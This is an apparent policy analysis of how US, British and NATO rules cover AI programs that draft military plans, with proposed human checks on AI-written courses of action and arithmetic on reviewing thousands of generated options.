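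President Trump's June 5 memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), calls for the most advanced models available "without delay" but also requires agencies to test and evaluate the AI they adopt. That general requirement covers planning programs, although no clause mentions them. The memorandum gave officials 120 days to submit standard test methods, some of which may stay secret, but it did not specify who must apply them to a particular program. It also ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 by September 3, 2026, but no new version appears to be public.

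The 30-day target for deploying new models comes from the January strategy. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) attributes it to the memorandum, whose text has no such deadline.

The United States Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires the Pentagon to assess every "major" AI system by January 1, 2028, using a standard framework due in June 2027. A system that supports military planning can qualify if it has at least 500 users a year and is tied to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. The board that removes barriers cannot waive this requirement because Congress made it law. But the assessments will come late, since a program that changes models every three months would go through about eight of them between the law's passage and the deadline.

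The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the next defense act on June 10, 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would create a repository of AI failures and near misses. It would also give more work to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. Most of the draft's AI rules concern the use of force, so they may not apply to planning programs. The repository would still be useful to planners if it accepted reports of planning errors caught in time, such as an order of march missing from a plan.

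### Britain and NATO

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) explicitly covers software for developing courses of action and planning logistics. Each use needs a risk rating, which determines who must approve that use, and any document produced with AI must state that fact. When a program replaces human work, the ministry must consider whether existing performance targets are still acceptable. The publication also recommends, but does not require, identifying other sources of information for operators who receive AI advice.

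The directive exempts common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot when the resulting material carries little risk. An officer who uses Copilot to draft an attack order should not qualify for the exemption, but may be the only person who knows Copilot was used. The ministry describes the directive as an "ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools did not exist yet.

NATO's principles are more general. As quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website, they call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. That wording could easily cover a planning program, but it does not specify what a staff officer should check.

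On a plain reading, the American and British rules would treat four programs as follows, assuming that a compromise of each would do serious harm:

| Program | US weapons directive | US law (Section 1533) | British directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts COAs for staffs across an army | Outside | Covered | Covered |
| Drafts COAs for one brigade, with 40 users | Outside | Outside | Covered |
| Ranks targets inside an artillery weapon system | Covered | Covered if it has 500 users | Covered |
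| Office chatbot that an officer uses to draft an order | Outside | Covered if it has 500 users | Depends on the risk |

Apart from the British label on finished documents, these rules apply to programs, not individual plans. A program that passes its assessment can still produce a bad draft, so staffs need their own ways to check drafts.

### Fast fielding or testing first

The Department of War argues that AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." It wants operators to try new systems and report back within days. This argument is stronger for planning programs than for weapons, because a draft plan has no effect until an officer approves it. Waiting also has risks, since staffs working by hand skip steps and forget things too. During the Iran campaign, Transportation Command got working tools within about a day of asking for them,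 which a six-month test would have prevented.

Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers should have been removed sooner, but argue that the Pentagon's ability to evaluate models has not kept up. In May 2026 the Pentagon expanded the list of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. Generative models do many tasks and change constantly, so a single test before deployment is no longer enough. Kane and Chaudhry also think haste can backfire, because officers will distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified and will work around it. In a letter of June 12, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would limit the risks if a rewritten weapons directive cut testing short.

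Learning through use is a poor way to find omissions, because officers can report only the errors they notice. An officer who doesn't notice that a plan omits a minefield won't report it, and will appear in the usage figures as a satisfied user. Finding omissions requires a test whose designers know what the plan should contain.

But 30 days is long enough to run a test that already exists. A command could keep a dozen secret planning packets with lists of required contents, much as MA-Bench does in public, and run each new model through them before switching. Writing the packets would take much longer, but the command could reuse them. The test would not reveal every new kind of error, so the command would still need reports from users. Someone would also have to insist on the test. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) found that the Pentagon's AI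 controls often exist in principle but are missing from the guidance that software programs follow, so officials must already know what to ask for.

### Six checks on a draft

The following costs are rough estimates for a brigade staff like the one at Arden:

| Check | People and time | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Officers write their own problem statements | 5 officers for 30 minutes | 2.5 |
| Checklist of required contents | 2 officers for 45 minutes | 1.5 |
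| Minimum difference between options | 1 officer for 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| Reviewer who argues the enemy's side | 1 officer for an hour, then 6 people for 30 minutes | 4 |
| Planted errors, in exercises only | 1 officer for an hour | 1 |
| Briefing from memory | 6 people for 20 minutes | 2 |

Without the planted errors, the checks take about ten person-hours. They add just under two hours to the schedule if the officers write their problem statements while the model is working and the enemy's advocate prepares while others do the next two checks. In the trial at the Command and General Staff College, software cut mission analysis from about five hours to two. Checks on this scale would use up more than half of the elapsed time saved, but most of the saving in person-hours would remain.

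Before anyone opens the draft, an officer from each staff section writes a few lines on what the brigade must do, what stands in its way and what could make a plan fail. They write separately so that the first person to speak does not set everyone's view. If the intelligence officer has written that the enemy's tanks may leave early, the staff are more likely to notice when the draft ignores this. The flight-planning experiments support this order of work indirectly, since pilots who saw the program's route first were less likely to examine the gap between the route and the storm. Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard found in 2021 that people followed bad AI advice less often when they had to think first, for example by giving their own answer, than when the program only explained its advice. Participants least liked the versions that required this, so tired officers may be tempted to skip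 the step. *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) recommends mandatory pauses for reflection in planning exercises but does not test them.

The checklist covers what every plan must contain, such as the order of march, refueling, and the decisions the commander may have to make. It should give most space to decision points and information needs, where language models leave out the most. Because a model can write a heading with nothing useful under it, the reviewer should copy out each answer, such as the first three units in the order of march, rather than tick a box. The best evidence on checklists comes from surgery, and it is mixed. In a 2009 study, deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent of patients after eight hospitals in different countries introduced a checklist, but a 2014 study of hospitals in Ontario found no significant improvement. A checklist also won't help reviewers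 notice something nobody knew to list, such as a ford.

The staff can compare the options using D, the measure of option diversity introduced earlier, and require a minimum of, for example, 0.5. At Arden, the three near-copies would fail and the set with the ford crossing would pass. The staff should agree on the list of choices before seeing the options, because otherwise it can pick a list that makes similar options look different. It should also leave out any throwaway options. Where the terrain allows only one sensible approach, the commander could waive the minimum and record why. FOX-GA showed that software can force options into different families, but no trial appears to have shown that a minimum score leads commanders to better plans.

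Next, an officer who did not work on the draft spends an hour trying to defeat it. In ordinary COA analysis the intelligence officer already plays the enemy, but may start from the enemy moves the model proposed. In the cockpit experiments, adding a second person who watched the same display did not reduce errors, so this reviewer should start from the original reports. The commander should choose someone who already doubts the plan, because the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that sincere dissenters stimulated more original thinking in a group than people playing devil's advocate. The reviewer also needs protection from the organizers, which Van Riper lacked in Millennium Challenge 2002.

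Planted errors measure how well the reviewers are doing. In an exercise, one officer alters a copy of the draft before the other checks begin, making at least half of the changes omissions. Suppose the reviewers catch 6 of 10 planted errors and also find 12 real ones. If the real errors are as hard to spot as the planted ones:

estimated real errors = 12 ÷ (6/10) = 20

About eight real errors would then remain. Ten planted errors give only a rough estimate, because the true catch rate could be from about 26 to 88 percent, which would leave between 2 and 34 real errors. If the staff pools several exercises and catches 60 of 100 planted errors, the range narrows to between 5 and 12 real errors. Airports test screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The study of doctors and AI-written messages also used planted errors. These examples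 are good evidence that planted errors can measure how well people check, but not that they improve checking. Planted errors are too dangerous to use in a live plan because one might reach the troops.

The last check is a briefing without notes by the officer who must carry out the plan. The commander of 1st Battalion would explain the task, say why the guns fire until 0830, and respond to a change, such as the loss of the bridge. The US Army already has a confirmation brief, in which subordinate leaders explain an order back to their commander right after receiving it. Removing the notes and adding a change would make it a better test of understanding. Richards and Arrington mention an Army finding that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need, which is a reason to have them give the briefing themselves. Evidence that this catches errors is mostly anecdotal, such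 as Pitts's story of the company commander who asked for the missing order of march.

### Reviewing 6,000 options an hour

These checks are designed for a handful of options, but two tools in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 in an hour. If 10 percent of 6,000 options were invalid, reviewers would have to find 600 bad ones. Reading all 6,000 at one minute each would take 100 person-hours, so a staff would need 100 reviewers to keep up with one tool. If the reviewers missed a third of the bad options, 200 would get through.

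Sampling can estimate how many options are bad, but it does little to remove them. A random sample of 100 takes 100 minutes to check and should contain about ten bad options. Finding ten would mean the error rate is probably between 5 and 18 percent. A staff could reject the whole batch on that basis, but if it keeps the batch, about 590 bad options remain. Sampling is also poor at finding rare errors. If ten of the 6,000 options would send troops into a friendly minefield, a sample of 100 has only a 15 percent chance of including any of them.

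Automatic filters can check every option for anything a computer can calculate, such as fuel, range and whether two missions need the same aircraft. Suppose the filter catches 80 percent of the bad options and wrongly rejects 2 percent of the good ones:

| | Good options | Bad options | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 5,400 | 600 | 10% |
| After filtering | 5,292 | 120 | 2.2% |

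This is a large improvement for almost no human time, but the remaining 120 flawed options are likely to be the hardest to spot, such as one that sends an infrared weapon under cloud. If the filter uses the same faulty data as the program that wrote the options, it will repeat the program's mistakes. The 108 good options it rejects may also include the most original ones. For example, a filter whose map lacks the southern ford would reject every plan to cross there. Filtering and sampling also cannot recover options the program never produced.

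Most of the bad options do no harm, because nobody will choose them. The 6,000 options in DASH 2 covered about 20 problems. If the software groups the options for each problem by their main choices and shows the best one from each of three groups, the staff has 60 to review. At ten minutes each, the review takes ten person-hours.

However, the top options may be worse than average if the program ranks them with a flawed simulation. If the simulation lets tanks cross a marsh at road speed, for example, it will show tanks sent through the marsh arriving first. Plans that use the marsh will then score highest and fill the top places, even if they were rare among the 6,000. Someone should therefore review the leading options without using that simulation, starting by checking the routes on a map.
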